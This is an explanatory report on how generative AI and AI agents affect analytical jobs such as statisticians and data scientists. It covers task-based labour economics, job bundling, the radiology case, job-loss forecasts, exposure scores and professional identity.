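# AI and Analytical Professions: Which Jobs Are Exposed, and What Happens to Professional Identity

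## Tasks, jobs and professions: what the question asks

The main product of an analytical job is a conclusion drawn from data. Statisticians, data scientists, financial analysts, market researchers and economists all hold such jobs. They work with numbers, code and text, and generative AI (software that produces text and code in response to written instructions) now handles all three. This raises practical questions about which parts of the work will pass to machines and what employers will then do with the people. It also raises a question about professional identity, since many analysts have built a career and a good deal of self-respect on a skill that few of their colleagues had.

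Statisticians are a useful group to follow through both questions because they have already met automation several times and have argued in print about the purpose of their profession since the middle of the nineteenth century. The profession is small. *Mathematicians and Statisticians*, part of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' guide to occupations, puts the number of American statistician jobs at about 32,200 in 2024.

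### The terms

A task is one unit of work within a job. For example, a hospital statistician might spend a week working out for managers whether text-message reminders reduce missed appointments. She meets the managers on Monday, cleans the appointment records on Tuesday and half of Wednesday, writes code and fits a model on Thursday, and drafts and presents a short report on Friday. Each of these activities is a task, and her job is the whole set. The UN's labour agency, the ILO (2007), defines a job as the tasks and duties that one person performs or is supposed to perform, and an occupation as a set of jobs whose main tasks and duties are very similar. A statistician who designs engine tests for a car maker therefore shares her occupation, even though their subject knowledge is quite different.

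Tasks matter here because technology takes over work task by task, while employment records count whole jobs. In *The Future of the Professions*, the economist Daniel Susskind and the legal technologist Richard Susskind (2018) wrote that many professionals see their work as indivisible, but once somebody breaks it into parts, many of the parts turn out to be routine enough for a less qualified person or a machine.

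Exposure is the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or greatly speed up. If AI could do or greatly speed up six of a hospital statistician's ten tasks, the job's exposure is 60 per cent. That figure does not show whether the hospital will keep her.

Automation means that AI does a task in place of a person, and augmentation means that AI helps a person who still does it. The same task can be automated or augmented. If the statistician asks an AI system for a cleaning script, reads it, corrects a rule that counted cancelled appointments as missed ones, and runs it, the task is augmented. If the hospital instead connects the system to its booking software, so that a clean file appears each morning and no one looks at the raw records, the task is automated. Economists say that technology "complements" workers in the first case and "substitutes" for them in the second. Susskind and Susskind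 expected the two to coexist for some time and substitution to dominate in the long run. They based this forecast on case studies and the pace of technical progress, without employment data.

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out many steps by itself, running code and using other software. The statistician could give one the folder of booking records and the managers' question. Zhu (2026) writes in *When Statisticians Can Also Be AI Engineers, What Could We Build?* that an agent can inspect the files, write and run code, examine the results and decide what to do next.

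### The steps of an analysis

"Doing the analysis" covers a series of different tasks, and AI may not be equally good at all of them. The reminder study would go roughly like this.

1. Agreeing the question. "Do reminders work?" is too vague for data to answer. For which patients, compared with what, over what period? Statisticians call the exact quantity that an analysis should estimate the estimand. The same records can serve several, as Sosa and Betancourt (2026), in *Statistics in the Age of AI*, point out: the average effect on all patients is one quantity, and the effect on those who actually got a message is another.
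2. Designing or obtaining the data. She could choose at random which clinics send reminders. Or she could use last year's records, in which the clinics that took up reminders may have been the better-run ones anyway.
3. Cleaning. This means organising the raw data, looking for inaccuracies, and adjusting and weighting the records, all of which Virginia Career VIEW's *Statisticians*, a careers guide, counts among the occupation's core tasks.
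4. Coding. She writes the program that links bookings to messages and works out who missed what.
5. Fitting. She estimates a statistical model, for instance one that relates missed appointments to reminders while allowing for age and clinic.
6. Checking. Do the model's assumptions hold, and does the answer survive a different but equally reasonable choice? Did the code do what she intended? A program that quietly drops every patient without a mobile number will run without an error message and return a wrong answer, which is called a silent failure.
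7. Interpreting. A fall in missed appointments at clinics that volunteered for the scheme may say little about clinics that did not.
8. Writing up. The report, with its charts and caveats, is the deliverable, the finished product the managers asked for.
9. Defending the result. A manager asks why she left out two clinics, and she owes him a reason (statisticians call this obligation answerability).

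The steps don't strictly follow their numbered order. Zhu gives the example of someone who asks an AI agent whether they sleep longer on days when they walk more. The agent compares step counts with sleep and finds a pattern, but the pattern depends on a few days with very few recorded steps. The person may have been inactive on those days, or may have taken the watch off. The problem appears during the checking step but concerns how the data came about, which is the second step. The wearer would have to supply the answer from memory, because it isn't in the file.

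Sosa and Betancourt distinguish between outputs, procedures and warrants. An output is a number, chart, model or piece of text. A procedure is the rule that turns information into that output. A warrant is the set of reasons and conditions that allow the output to support a claim. Someone can do the coding and fitting perfectly and still produce an output without a warrant if there is a fault in the question or in how the records were created.

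### What makes an occupation a profession

Sociologists have long set some occupations apart as professions. The best-known short definition, from Andrew Abbott's 1988 book, is "exclusive occupational groups applying somewhat abstract knowledge to particular cases" (quoted in Carrigan, 2023). According to 2Civility's *Future Law*, the Susskinds find four features that all professions share to some degree: specialised knowledge, credentials for entry, rules governing members' work, and common values. Behind these features the Susskinds see a "grand bargain". The public and the state let members provide certain services, often exclusively, and in return trust them to look after the knowledge involved.

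Medicine and law fit this picture well, and statistics fits it in part. Statistics has a body of specialised knowledge, and people usually enter the field with a master's degree. It also has written standards. Holders of the British title described in the Royal Statistical Society's *Chartered Statistician* go through peer review and commit to a code of conduct. But the profession has little control over who may practise. American accreditation is based on a portfolio of work and lasts five years before renewal, but Penn State's *P-STAT Accreditation* states that it is voluntary and not required to practise. Accreditation is also recent. The International Statistical Institute's *Discussion Paper on Accreditation of Statisticians* dates the British scheme to 1993, the Australian to 1996, the Canadian to 2004 and the American to 2010. No law stops anyone in an office from running a regression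 and circulating the result. Drug development is a partial exception, since international guidelines for clinical trials require a named trial statistician.

Abbott argues that abstraction sets professions apart, so he would not have thought statisticians' lack of a licence fatal. Beauticians can get licences and estate agents can write ethics codes, he remarks in a passage that *The professions as an object of study* (2008) reproduces. People who command an abstract body of knowledge can redefine their problems, keep outsiders off them and take over new ones, as doctors did with alcoholism and obesity. Statisticians have moved on to new problems before and might do so again. But if their hold on the work rests almost entirely on knowing what others do not, AI that gives anyone a usable part of that knowledge probably weakens their position more than it would a licensed group's. Eriksen and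 Andreassen (2025), in *Symposium*, count recent AI tools among the changes that have spread professional knowledge more widely, though they think the idea of a profession is still worth keeping.

All of this can happen without anyone losing a job. Professional identity is a person's sense of who they are, drawn from their occupation, its skills and its standing. *Cross-Disciplinary Insights into Professional Identity Formation (PIF)*, quoting earlier research, defines it more briefly as a person's understanding of "who am I as a professional".

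For professionals the answer depends heavily on tasks. *Identity Work within and beyond the Professions* (Lepisto, Crosina and Pratt, 2015) cites research which found that "what they do" defines professionals more than the organisation they belong to. That research followed doctors in training. Applying it to data analysts is a small inference, because software engineers described much the same loss of self when AI took over writing code (*The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering*, 2026). The hospital statistician might keep her title and salary but spend her days reviewing models that an agent has fitted, and lose the part of the work she was proud of. Researchers call this an identity threat.

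### Automation in statistics before AI

"Computer" was once a job title. Smithsonian Magazine's *Before Computers Were Machines, They Were Women* (2026) describes people who calculated for banks, government offices, navigators and engineers. The work took mathematical skill and a tolerance for repetition. In the early twentieth century, it was one of the few careers besides teaching and nursing that seemed to be opening to women with degrees. Statistics also depended on human computers. *No Intelligence Without Statistics* (2025) recounts how teams of them did multivariate analysis (the study of many measurements at once) by hand at the Indian Statistical Institute, headed by Mahalanobis. In the United States, James Glover, who began teaching advanced statistics at the University of Michigan in 1904, founded one of the first statistical laboratories. According to the American Statistical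 Association (2006), economic work paid the wages in such laboratories.

Statisticians were anxious to distinguish their work from calculation well before machines could do the calculating. In 1849 the London Statistical Society wrote in its annual report that a man could be "a very able calculator and yet but a second-rate statist" (an older word for statistician). Gorst-Rasmussen (2026) quotes this line in *Statistical Leadership of What?* and recalls his first job, at a Danish hospital in 2004. The physician who hired him officially registered him as a "statistical calculator", which he is fairly sure was a joke.

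Electronic machines eventually took over the arithmetic, and the human computers' occupation disappeared. Statisticians kept theirs, and machine calculation gave them new things to do. Zhu's example is the bootstrap, a method from 1979 in which the analyst draws thousands of new samples from the existing data to see how much an estimate varies, which would have been hopeless by hand.

Software then took over more than arithmetic. With S and its successor R, two programming environments for data analysis, a statistician could publish a method as a package that a researcher who had never met its author could install and run with the default settings. In the 1980s others built expert systems, programs meant to choose a suitable procedure, prompt the user for missing information and explain the recommendation. In 1998 Gerald Hahn and Roger Hoerl, two statisticians writing about business and industry,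 called what they saw "statistics without statisticians".

Data science came next, and this time the difficulty was who would own the work. During the 1990s several statisticians urged their colleagues to adopt the name "data science", because computing and data mining (searching large datasets for patterns) were overshadowing their field. *Data Science from 1963 to 2012* (2023) records that they failed. *Statistics at a Crossroads; Who is for the Challenge?* (2025) explains that companies adopted the term anyway, for staff who could combine statistics with databases and systems spread over many machines. The Bureau of Labor Statistics now lists data scientists as a separate occupation, usually entered with a bachelor's degree. Demand for analysis therefore grew, but much of the growth went to people with a different title and often different training, which makes this history less reassuring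 than it may seem.

It is also an imperfect guide because a package would fit whatever model its user asked for, but the user had to know what to ask for. As Gorst-Rasmussen points out, earlier tools made it easier to run an analysis that someone had already chosen, while AI also makes it easier to choose one.

### What AI could do by late 2026

By late 2026 AI systems could write analysis code, fit large collections of models, propose diagnostic checks, draw charts and draft an interpretation. Sosa and Betancourt list all of these, along with help with mathematical derivations and simulation studies. The way people used the systems had also changed. In a chat, the analyst asks for code, copies it into her own software, runs it and returns with the error message, so she is still involved in every step. With an agent, a type of system that accounts for a growing share of AI use, she supplies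 the files and an objective and gets back a cleaned dataset, a fitted model or a whole report. These outputs cover every step in the list above from cleaning to writing up. The user need not be a statistician. Gorst-Rasmussen imagines a colleague who brings him an appropriately hedged finding from an AI model and asks whether he can say it in public. Developers had paid less attention to the early steps. Zhu reviewed a selection of agents for data analysis and study design and found little documented support for questioning the user during the work.

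Whether AI can do a task, whether people use it for that task, and what happens to the worker are separate questions, and arguments about AI and analytical jobs often go wrong by treating them as one. Suppose an AI agent can clean appointment records as well as a hospital's statistician can. The hospital may still forbid it to use patient data, in which case her work stays the same. If the hospital does allow it, managers might cut her post, ask her for three times as many studies, or keep her job and pay the same while the work becomes something she no longer recognises as hers.

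## Economic theory of partly automated jobs

What an employer does with an analyst once AI can do some of her tasks depends largely on costs and demand. For a hospital statistician, the relevant questions include how much the AI costs, how many more studies managers would request if each took half as long, and whether they can hand over the data cleaning without disturbing the rest of her work. Economists analyze such questions with the task model, which they developed around an earlier generation of computers.

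### The task model

The model grew out of a puzzle that Autor (2024) recalls in *Automation, New Work, & Human Expertise*: the real wages of Americans without a college education fell after 1980, even though these workers were becoming scarcer relative to graduates, which should have raised their pay. In 2003 David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane proposed studying which tasks computers did within jobs. They called a task routine if a programmer could write its steps as explicit rules. Computers took over keeping a ledger, which was routine. Designing an experiment was non-routine because nobody could write the rules, but cheap calculation made the people who did it more productive.

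In the model, a task goes to whichever worker or machine does it more cheaply. Suppose the hospital pays its statistician $60 an hour and she cleans one clinic's records in half an hour. Her work costs $30 per clinic, so the task goes to software if it can do the work properly for less. Let w be the hourly wage, r the hourly cost of the machine, and a and b the amounts that the worker and the machine finish in an hour. The task goes to the machine when r/b is less than w/a. A lower wage can therefore keep a task from being automated.

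Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo (2018) described three effects of automating a task. Workers lose the income attached to it (the displacement effect). The product also becomes cheaper, so customers buy more of it and employers need more labour for the remaining tasks (the productivity effect). Finally, new tasks appear in which people have the advantage, as when machine calculation made the bootstrap available to statisticians. These effects do not necessarily balance. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate by Acemoglu and Restrepo that new tasks in the United States roughly kept pace with automated ones from 1947 to 1987 but appeared at about half their rate from 1987 to 2017.

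Generative AI fits the cost comparison well enough, but not the rule that routine work is automated first. A language model learns from examples, so nobody has to write the rules down. Choosing a regression model and wording a caveat both counted as non-routine in 2003, and AI now does both. Use has accordingly shifted towards cognitive work. Korinek and colleagues divide American jobs into cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office work) and all others. On a measure based on use of Claude, Anthropic's AI system, tasks with substantial AI use take up about 22 per cent of working time in cognitive occupations and 1 per cent in the others, with use that only assists a worker counted at half.

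### Hours, prices and demand

Take an analysis that needs 40 hours of a statistician's time. Preparation, coding and reporting take 24 of them. Agreeing the question, designing the study, checking, interpreting and defending the result take the other 16. AI then cuts the 24 hours to 6, so the analysis takes 22 hours, or 55 per cent of what it took before. (The figures are invented.)

Whether she ends up with less work depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one percent. Call it e, and suppose it is the same at every price. If the price of an analysis follows its labour cost and wages stay put, the price falls to 0.55 of its old level and clients buy 0.55^(−e) times as many analyses. Each takes 0.55 times as long. Total hours therefore become 0.55 × 0.55^(−e), or 0.55^(1−e), times the old level. For a department that used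 to produce 100 analyses a year in 4,000 hours, this gives:

| Elasticity of demand | Analyses a year | Hours a year | Change in hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 135 | 2,970 | 26% fewer |
| 1 | 182 | 4,000 | none |
| 1.5 | 245 | 5,390 | 35% more |

The same tool, with the same saving per analysis, can therefore remove a quarter of the work or add a third to it. In the middle row, total hours stay the same, but time spent on preparation, coding and reporting drops from 2,400 hours to about 1,090, while time spent on the other tasks rises from 1,600 to about 2,910. That might be a large change for a statistician who entered the field because she enjoys writing code.

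Few hospital managers pay by the analysis, so what deters them from requesting one is mostly the wait. A shorter wait may lead them to ask questions they had never bothered to ask, but it may not if they have only so many decisions to make.

Even if AI cut the 24 hours of preparation, coding and reporting to zero, the analysis would still take 16 hours, so output per hour could rise to at most 2.5 times its original level (40/16). Going further would require AI to shorten the agreeing, checking and defending as well. Those tasks could even grow. If reading the AI's code adds four hours of checking to the 22-hour analysis, for example, the total rises to 26 hours and the saving shrinks from 45 to 35 per cent. Korinek and colleagues build a similar limit into their model of the whole economy. They assume that more of one task is a poor substitute for another, so spending shifts towards the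 tasks that AI has not made cheaper.

### Which tasks go

This arithmetic counts an hour spent agreeing on what quantity to estimate the same as an hour spent tidying column names, though far fewer people could do the former. Autor and Thompson (2025) start from that difference in *Expertise*. They assume that workers can do only tasks at or below their own level of expertise, and that they must do every task in their job that isn't automated. If automation removes the easy tasks, the job becomes harder on average, its pay rises, and fewer people qualify for it. If automation removes the hard tasks, less trained people can enter, and pay falls as their numbers grow.

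Their main example is two clerical jobs that computers changed about equally. Accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving. Between 1980 and 2018, their number in the United States fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their average real hourly pay rose from $13.07 to $18.17. Stock and inventory clerks lost the checking and pricing that had needed some training and kept the counting and stocking. Their number grew from 538,000 to 1.48 million, and their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43. Thompson's other example, in an article from MIT Sloan, is taxi drivers, whose pay fell and whose number rose after GPS made detailed knowledge of local streets unnecessary.

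Two clerical jobs and taxi driving are too few cases to establish the idea, so Autor and Thompson tested it on 303 occupations over the same period. They scored each task by the words in its official description, reasoning that descriptions of expert tasks use rare words specific to one field, and compared the tasks listed in 1977 with those listed in 2018. Occupations whose expertise requirements rose saw higher pay and lower employment relative to the rest of the economy, and those whose requirements fell saw the reverse. Separately, occupations that gained tasks grew, and those that lost tasks shrank. Course slides from MIT (2026) slightly qualify the prediction that pay falls when a job loses its expert tasks. The remaining work also becomes more productive, so wages may stay flat instead.

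The fall in the number of accounting clerks has another possible explanation, which Autor and Thompson acknowledge. They assume an elasticity of demand above one. If demand for bookkeeping was less elastic than that, the number of clerks could have fallen simply because firms needed only so much bookkeeping, however cheap it became.

The effect of AI on analysts depends largely on whether coding and model fitting are the tasks that require the most expertise, which probably differs from job to job. For a statistician who designs clinical trials, writing the program is a supporting task. If AI does it, she spends more of her week on design and interpretation, which fewer people can do, and the theory suggests that pay will rise and the occupation will become smaller and more selective. For an analyst in a marketing department, knowing how to write the query and run the regression may be the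 hardest part of the job and the reason the firm hired her rather than someone from sales. If AI does that part, someone from sales can do the rest. The analyst can then lose her wage premium even if nobody loses a job, and the number of people doing analysis might well increase.

### Jobs as bundles

Autor and Thompson assume that the remaining tasks stay together in one job. Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu build their theory around whether they do, in their book *Messy Jobs* (2026) and their working paper *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (2026). They argue that employers pay for jobs, and that a job is a bundle of tasks that may be cheap or expensive to separate. *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* models a job with two tasks. AI can help a worker with one of them, or do that task on its own while a person does the other. Where separation is cheap (a weak bundle), AI takes over the task and the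 job narrows, and workers lose out if demand for the product is inelastic enough. Where separation is costly (a strong bundle), AI improves the work but the person still sells the whole service.

*The task is not the job*, an essay in Garicano's newsletter Silicon Continent, describes the travel agent's job as a weak bundle because booking flights was easy to separate from the rest of the work. The number of American travel agents has fallen by over 60 per cent from its peak in the dot-com years. Those who stayed moved into planning expensive trips, and average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87 per cent of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99 per cent in 2025. Garicano's example of a strong bundle is the job of the accountant, who interprets the tax code for a particular client, signs the audit and is liable for it. A well-known 2013 study put the probability of automating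 accountants and auditors at 94 per cent, yet the United States still employs 1.6 million of them.

In Garicano's account, a job's tasks stay bundled partly because nobody knows in advance which ones a customer will need. A manager who asks a hospital statistician for one table may then need to know why two clinics are missing from it. Doing one task also helps with others. Because the statistician cleaned the records herself, she knows that one clinic logs cancellations as missed appointments, and she reads its results with that in mind. Responsibility matters too, because when AI drafts and a person signs, it is hard to say afterwards whose mistake it was, and clients and regulators want somebody to blame.

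By these tests, a clinical trial, with its named statistician, is a strong bundle. A sales dashboard that an analyst refreshes every month looks weak because everyone knows in advance what it will contain. Messiness alone doesn't make a bundle strong. Coy's *May Your Job Be Messy* reports Garicano's own counterexample: a receptionist's visitors all want something different, but a kiosk may still replace the receptionist because the thinking involved is easy.

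Garicano adds that a job is also protected if it carries the authority to settle matters that no contract or procedure covers. Someone has to decide which department loses its budget, for example, and people accept the decision more readily from a person who will bear the consequences. Most analysts advise the people who hold this authority, so it protects the statistician's managers more than it protects her.

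### Radiologists since 2016

Radiology has become the standard test of the argument because the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton made a definite forecast about it in 2016. He told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now", and he expected AI to read scans better than they did within five years, or perhaps ten. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) quotes him in full and reports that radiologists are in short supply ten years later.

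Deena Mousa's article for Works in Progress, *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, reports that American training programmes in diagnostic radiology offered a record 1,208 places in 2025, 4 per cent more than the year before. Mousa puts radiologists' average income that year at $520,000, while Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*, puts it at $571,000. Meanwhile, regulators have cleared more than 700 AI models for radiology.

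Several of Mousa's explanations match the theory. A 2012 study found that radiologists in three hospitals spent only 36 per cent of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest supervising examinations, talking to other doctors, teaching and doing other tasks. The share will be higher for some radiologists who don't teach. Demand for scans was also elastic. When hospitals moved from film to digital images in the early 2000s, the median wait for an emergency patient's X-ray report fell from 76 hours to 38. Between 2000 and 2008 the number of scans per thousand insured Americans rose by 60 per cent, and no radiologists lost their jobs.

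Other explanations for the continued demand for radiologists have little to do with task bundles. An ageing population needs more scans. American regulators also apply much stricter requirements to software that works without a doctor than to software that assists one, and some malpractice insurers refuse to cover a diagnosis that no doctor has reviewed. Most of statisticians' work has no such legal protection, so comparing them with radiologists makes their jobs look safer than they are.

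The example also doesn't rule out that fewer radiologists could do the same work. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists while their hospital system introduced an AI tool for detecting blood clots in the lungs. The number of scans rose by 16 per cent, but the number each radiologist handled in a month nearly doubled. If both figures cover the same scans, roughly 40 per cent fewer radiologists were reading them in a given month. The others may have moved to different scans, which is easy during a shortage of radiologists.

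The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, quoted in Willison (2025), draws a different lesson. As far as he can tell, nobody has identified a task at which radiologists still beat AI, yet they keep their jobs, so perhaps the idea of a job as a bundle of tasks is incomplete. He suspects people find it plausible mainly for jobs they don't know well. Mousa would dispute his premise, since in her account the models cover only a small part of what radiologists look at and often do worse outside the hospital that trained them. But his warning that a list of tasks may not fully describe a job also applies to the nine-step list of an analysis.

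### Agents that take the whole bundle

A strong bundle protects a job because passing work between a person and AI takes time and loses information, as when AI cleans the data, a person writes the code and AI drafts the report. An agent that does all three tasks in one run hands over its work only once, at the end. It has also read every record it cleaned, so it can carry some of the knowledge from one task to the next that the statistician used to carry.

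*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) models this formally. When AI performs a chain of steps, the worker needs only the skill to verify the last one, and many steps take less time to check than to do. Because the job requires less skill, her wage falls. It then costs the firm less to have her wait for a hand-off, so it has one less reason to give her a broad job. How far this applies to statistics depends on how hard the work is to verify. To catch a silent failure in an agent's analysis, a checker may need to know nearly as much as the person who once did the analysis, in which case neither the required skill nor the wage falls.

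Garicano accepts this logic. In a talk summarised in Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), he says that unbundling is the real threat to workers. If coordination becomes cheap, he says, AI will take more tasks and leave only shells of jobs, which many more people could fill for less money. Coy thinks coordinating with an AI system is already nearly free, so the two sides disagree about how fast coordination costs are falling.

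*Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) shows that a senior job may survive with its tasks still bundled while the less expert role that used to do the automated task disappears. In the hospital example, the statistician would keep all her work, but her assistant's job would disappear.

### Forecasts of office job losses

In the best-known forecast of this kind, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within one to five years. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, argued in a July 2026 essay that AI had caused no material rise in American unemployment (Fortune, 2026). The two positions are compatible because Amodei's five years run to 2030, although the early end of his range has already passed. Garicano replies that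 the forecast confuses automating tasks with abolishing jobs, but he accepts that AI is disrupting entry-level work.

In September 2026, Korinek, McCrory and colleagues set out what would have to be true for losses on that scale to occur. Their paper for the Anthropic Institute projects the American economy to 2030 under three sets of assumptions, without assigning probabilities to them.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
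|---|---|---|---|
| *Assumptions for 2030* | | | |
| Share of all work tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those tasks actually done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where people use AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that automates | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| *Results in 2030* | | | |
| Output, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
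| Cognitive employment, compared with mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Cognitive pay, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Only the extreme scenario produces unemployment in Amodei's range. Besides capable AI, it requires that firms use AI on most of the tasks it can affect, that nearly all of that use replace people, that no new tasks appear, and that displaced office workers find it about four times as hard as usual to move into other kinds of work. In that scenario, wages in the other occupations end up a third higher than they would have been without AI. When the same researchers surveyed 10,980 American adults and put the median answers into the model, the result was close to the substantial scenario.

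The model is too coarse to predict much about statisticians. Its cognitive group covers 62 per cent of American workers, from chief executives to shop assistants, and everyone in it earns the same wage. It contains no junior jobs, so it can't be used to test the part of Amodei's forecast that attracted the most attention. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that they also leave out expertise and bundling, so a reader who finds Garicano persuasive can account for his argument only by choosing a lower share of automation. About half of the conversations in Claude's chat application already look like delegation, as does about three quarters of the use through other companies' software.

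### What the theory leaves open

In a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Tawil sorts forecasters into three groups. The alarmed expect AI to replace much white-collar labour within roughly a decade, the patient expect several decades of gradual change, and the excited expect more new work than lost work. The task model can produce all three outcomes. It doesn't specify the elasticity of demand for analysis, or provide a way to tell from a job description how much it would cost to separate the job's tasks.

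Changes in pay and employment together would help show how AI has affected analytical work. If statisticians become fewer and better paid, AI has probably automated their easier tasks. If the number of people doing analysis grows while their pay falls, it has probably automated the harder ones. A fall in both would suggest that clients had little use for more analysis at the lower price. These inferences are rough, because interest rates and hospital budgets also affect pay and employment.

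Records available by late 2026 may also come too early. All three Anthropic scenarios start from the same measurements of AI use in mid-2026 and diverge almost entirely after 2027, so the labour market would be calm in 2026 under any of them. The economists behind the scenarios think the next year or two could show which path the economy is on, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026).

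## Exposure scores and how they rank analytical jobs

To apply the task model to a real occupation, we first need to know which of its tasks AI affects. Exposure scores are attempts to work this out for every occupation in a country. Scores that look like percentages often measure something else. Those made since the release of ChatGPT generally put analytical work well above the average job, but they differ on which analytical jobs rank highest.

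### From a task list to a number

American exposure scores usually start with O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes about 18,000 tasks across roughly 900 occupations. For economists, one task is to compile, analyse and report data that explain economic phenomena and forecast market trends. Researchers have people or, increasingly, language models rate what AI can do with each task, then average the ratings for each occupation.

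Most later work borrows its rule from a 2023 paper by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues. As Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026) explain in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, the raters ask whether a large language model could cut the time a task takes by at least half without lowering quality. They label the task E1 if the model could do so on its own, E2 if it would need additional software built on top of it, and E0 if it could not do so either way. There are three versions of the score, which differ only in how they treat E2:

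- α counts E1 tasks only.
- β counts E1 tasks fully and E2 tasks at half weight (E1 + 0.5 E2).
- γ counts both fully.

Suppose a hospital statistician has ten tasks, with labels invented for this example. Three are E1: writing code, drafting the report and putting a result into plain words. Four are E2 because the model would need access to the hospital's data: cleaning the booking records, linking them to the message logs, fitting the model and drawing the charts. The other three are E0: agreeing on the question, persuading clinics to take part and defending the result. Then α = 3/10 = 0.30, β = (3 + 0.5 × 4)/10 = 0.50, and γ = 7/10 = 0.70.

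The job is the same in all three cases. Giving E2 half credit was a sensible compromise in 2023, when much of the additional software was hypothetical. AI agents that open files and run code are this kind of software, so by late 2026 the 0.70 score is arguably the better reading of the same ratings.

A task counts in full towards the exposure score once AI halves its time, so a score of 0.70 doesn't mean that AI does 70 per cent of the work. If a job has ten equally long tasks and AI exactly halves the time for seven of them, the job scores 0.70 but still needs 65 per cent of its old hours. A task that AI shortens by 45 per cent doesn't count at all.

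The result also depends on how the tasks are weighted. O*NET publishes an importance rating from 1 to 5 for most tasks, and many researchers use it. If the statistician's three unexposed tasks rate 5 and the other seven rate 3, β falls from 0.50 to 15/36, or 0.42.

Using this rule, Eloundou and colleagues found that about 80 per cent of American workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed. The ILO has extended the approach to the rest of the world, most recently in a May 2025 index. It has also tried to separate automation from augmentation, which the American rule does not distinguish.

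### Scores from before ChatGPT

The best-known older score comes from Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, whose study also produced the 94 per cent figure for accountants. They used a machine-learning model to estimate the probability that computers could take over each of 702 occupations, and classed about 47 per cent of American jobs as high-risk. *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026) lists the three obstacles to automation that they assumed: perceiving and handling objects, creative intelligence and social intelligence. Frey and Osborne's estimates were 61 per cent for market research analysts, 66 per cent for statistical assistants and less than 5 per cent for mathematicians.

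Generative AI has weakened the second obstacle considerably, and the ranking has changed with it. Mathematicians score higher than the other two groups on Microsoft's newer measure, which Broady and colleagues compare with the old one.

Michael Webb compared the wording of AI patents with task descriptions. Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans asked people in an online survey whether ten AI applications were related to the abilities that jobs require. Both methods can cover every occupation with little work. But a job may require an ability that is closely related to AI, such as mathematical reasoning, even though AI can't yet do any of the job's tasks from start to finish.

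### Scores from recorded use

Companies that run AI systems can see what people ask for, and two of them have turned their records into scores.

*Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, sampled about 100,000 American conversations with Bing Copilot, a free chatbot, from January to September 2024. It used a second sample of the same size, in which users had clicked a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, to study satisfaction. A language model matched the conversations to 332 general work activities that many occupations share, such as analysing market conditions.

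Each conversation got two sets of labels, one for what the user was trying to do and one for what the AI did. If a user asks how to print a document, the user is trying to operate office equipment and the AI is training them to use it. In 40 per cent of conversations, the two sets had no activity in common.

An occupation's score is the sum of w × c × s over its activities, where w is the activity's share of the occupation's work, c is the share of conversations in which the AI completed the user's task, and s is the share in which it could handle at least a moderate part of the activity. Activities that make up less than 0.05 per cent of use count as zero. The published score is the average of the scores for the user's side and the AI's side.

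Data scientists have an exposure score of 0.36. Activities that people bring to Copilot often enough to count towards the score make up 77 per cent of data scientists' work. The completion rate is 86 per cent and the scope figure is 51 per cent. Interpreters and translators have the highest score, 0.49.

These numbers are useful only for comparing occupations, because the amount of work counted as covered depends heavily on the cut-off for "often enough". Tomlinson and colleagues show that almost no American worker has half of their work covered when the cut-off is 1 per cent of use, but almost every worker does when it is 0.01 per cent.

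Data scientists also probably owe much of their rank to writing, editing and looking things up rather than to data analysis. They do plenty of these tasks, and users were happiest with the chatbot's help on them. Users gave their worst ratings to visual design and to data analysis, including processing data, calculating financial figures and analysing scientific data. Mathematicians had the lowest completion rate of the 40 highest-scoring occupations, at 74 per cent. These results come from a 2024 chatbot, so they are a poor guide to what agents can do with a dataset now.

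Members of the Royal Statistical Society's AI Task Force, writing in *Significance*, mocked the conclusion readers might draw from the list, that "all you need is an API key" to have a data scientist on call around the clock. Microsoft didn't draw that conclusion either, and warned in a follow-up, *Applicability vs. job displacement*, that O*NET may list "writing reports" as a task but leaves out the judgment and specialist knowledge needed to do it well.

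*Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026) introduced Anthropic's measure, observed exposure. A task counts only if Eloundou and colleagues rated it E1 or E2 and people use Claude for it at work often enough. Tasks that Claude carries out automatically get full weight, and tasks on which it assists a person get half. An occupation's score is the average across its tasks, weighted by the time each takes.

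Suppose the hospital statistician spends 30 per cent of her time cleaning data and 20 per cent writing code, and Claude is widely used for both. If firms have automated the cleaning but people still write code with Claude's help, cleaning contributes all of its 30 points and coding contributes half of its 20, so her observed exposure is at least 40 per cent. This figure is closer to a true share of the job than Microsoft's, but it describes how people in general use Claude for these tasks, and her own hospital may use no AI at all.

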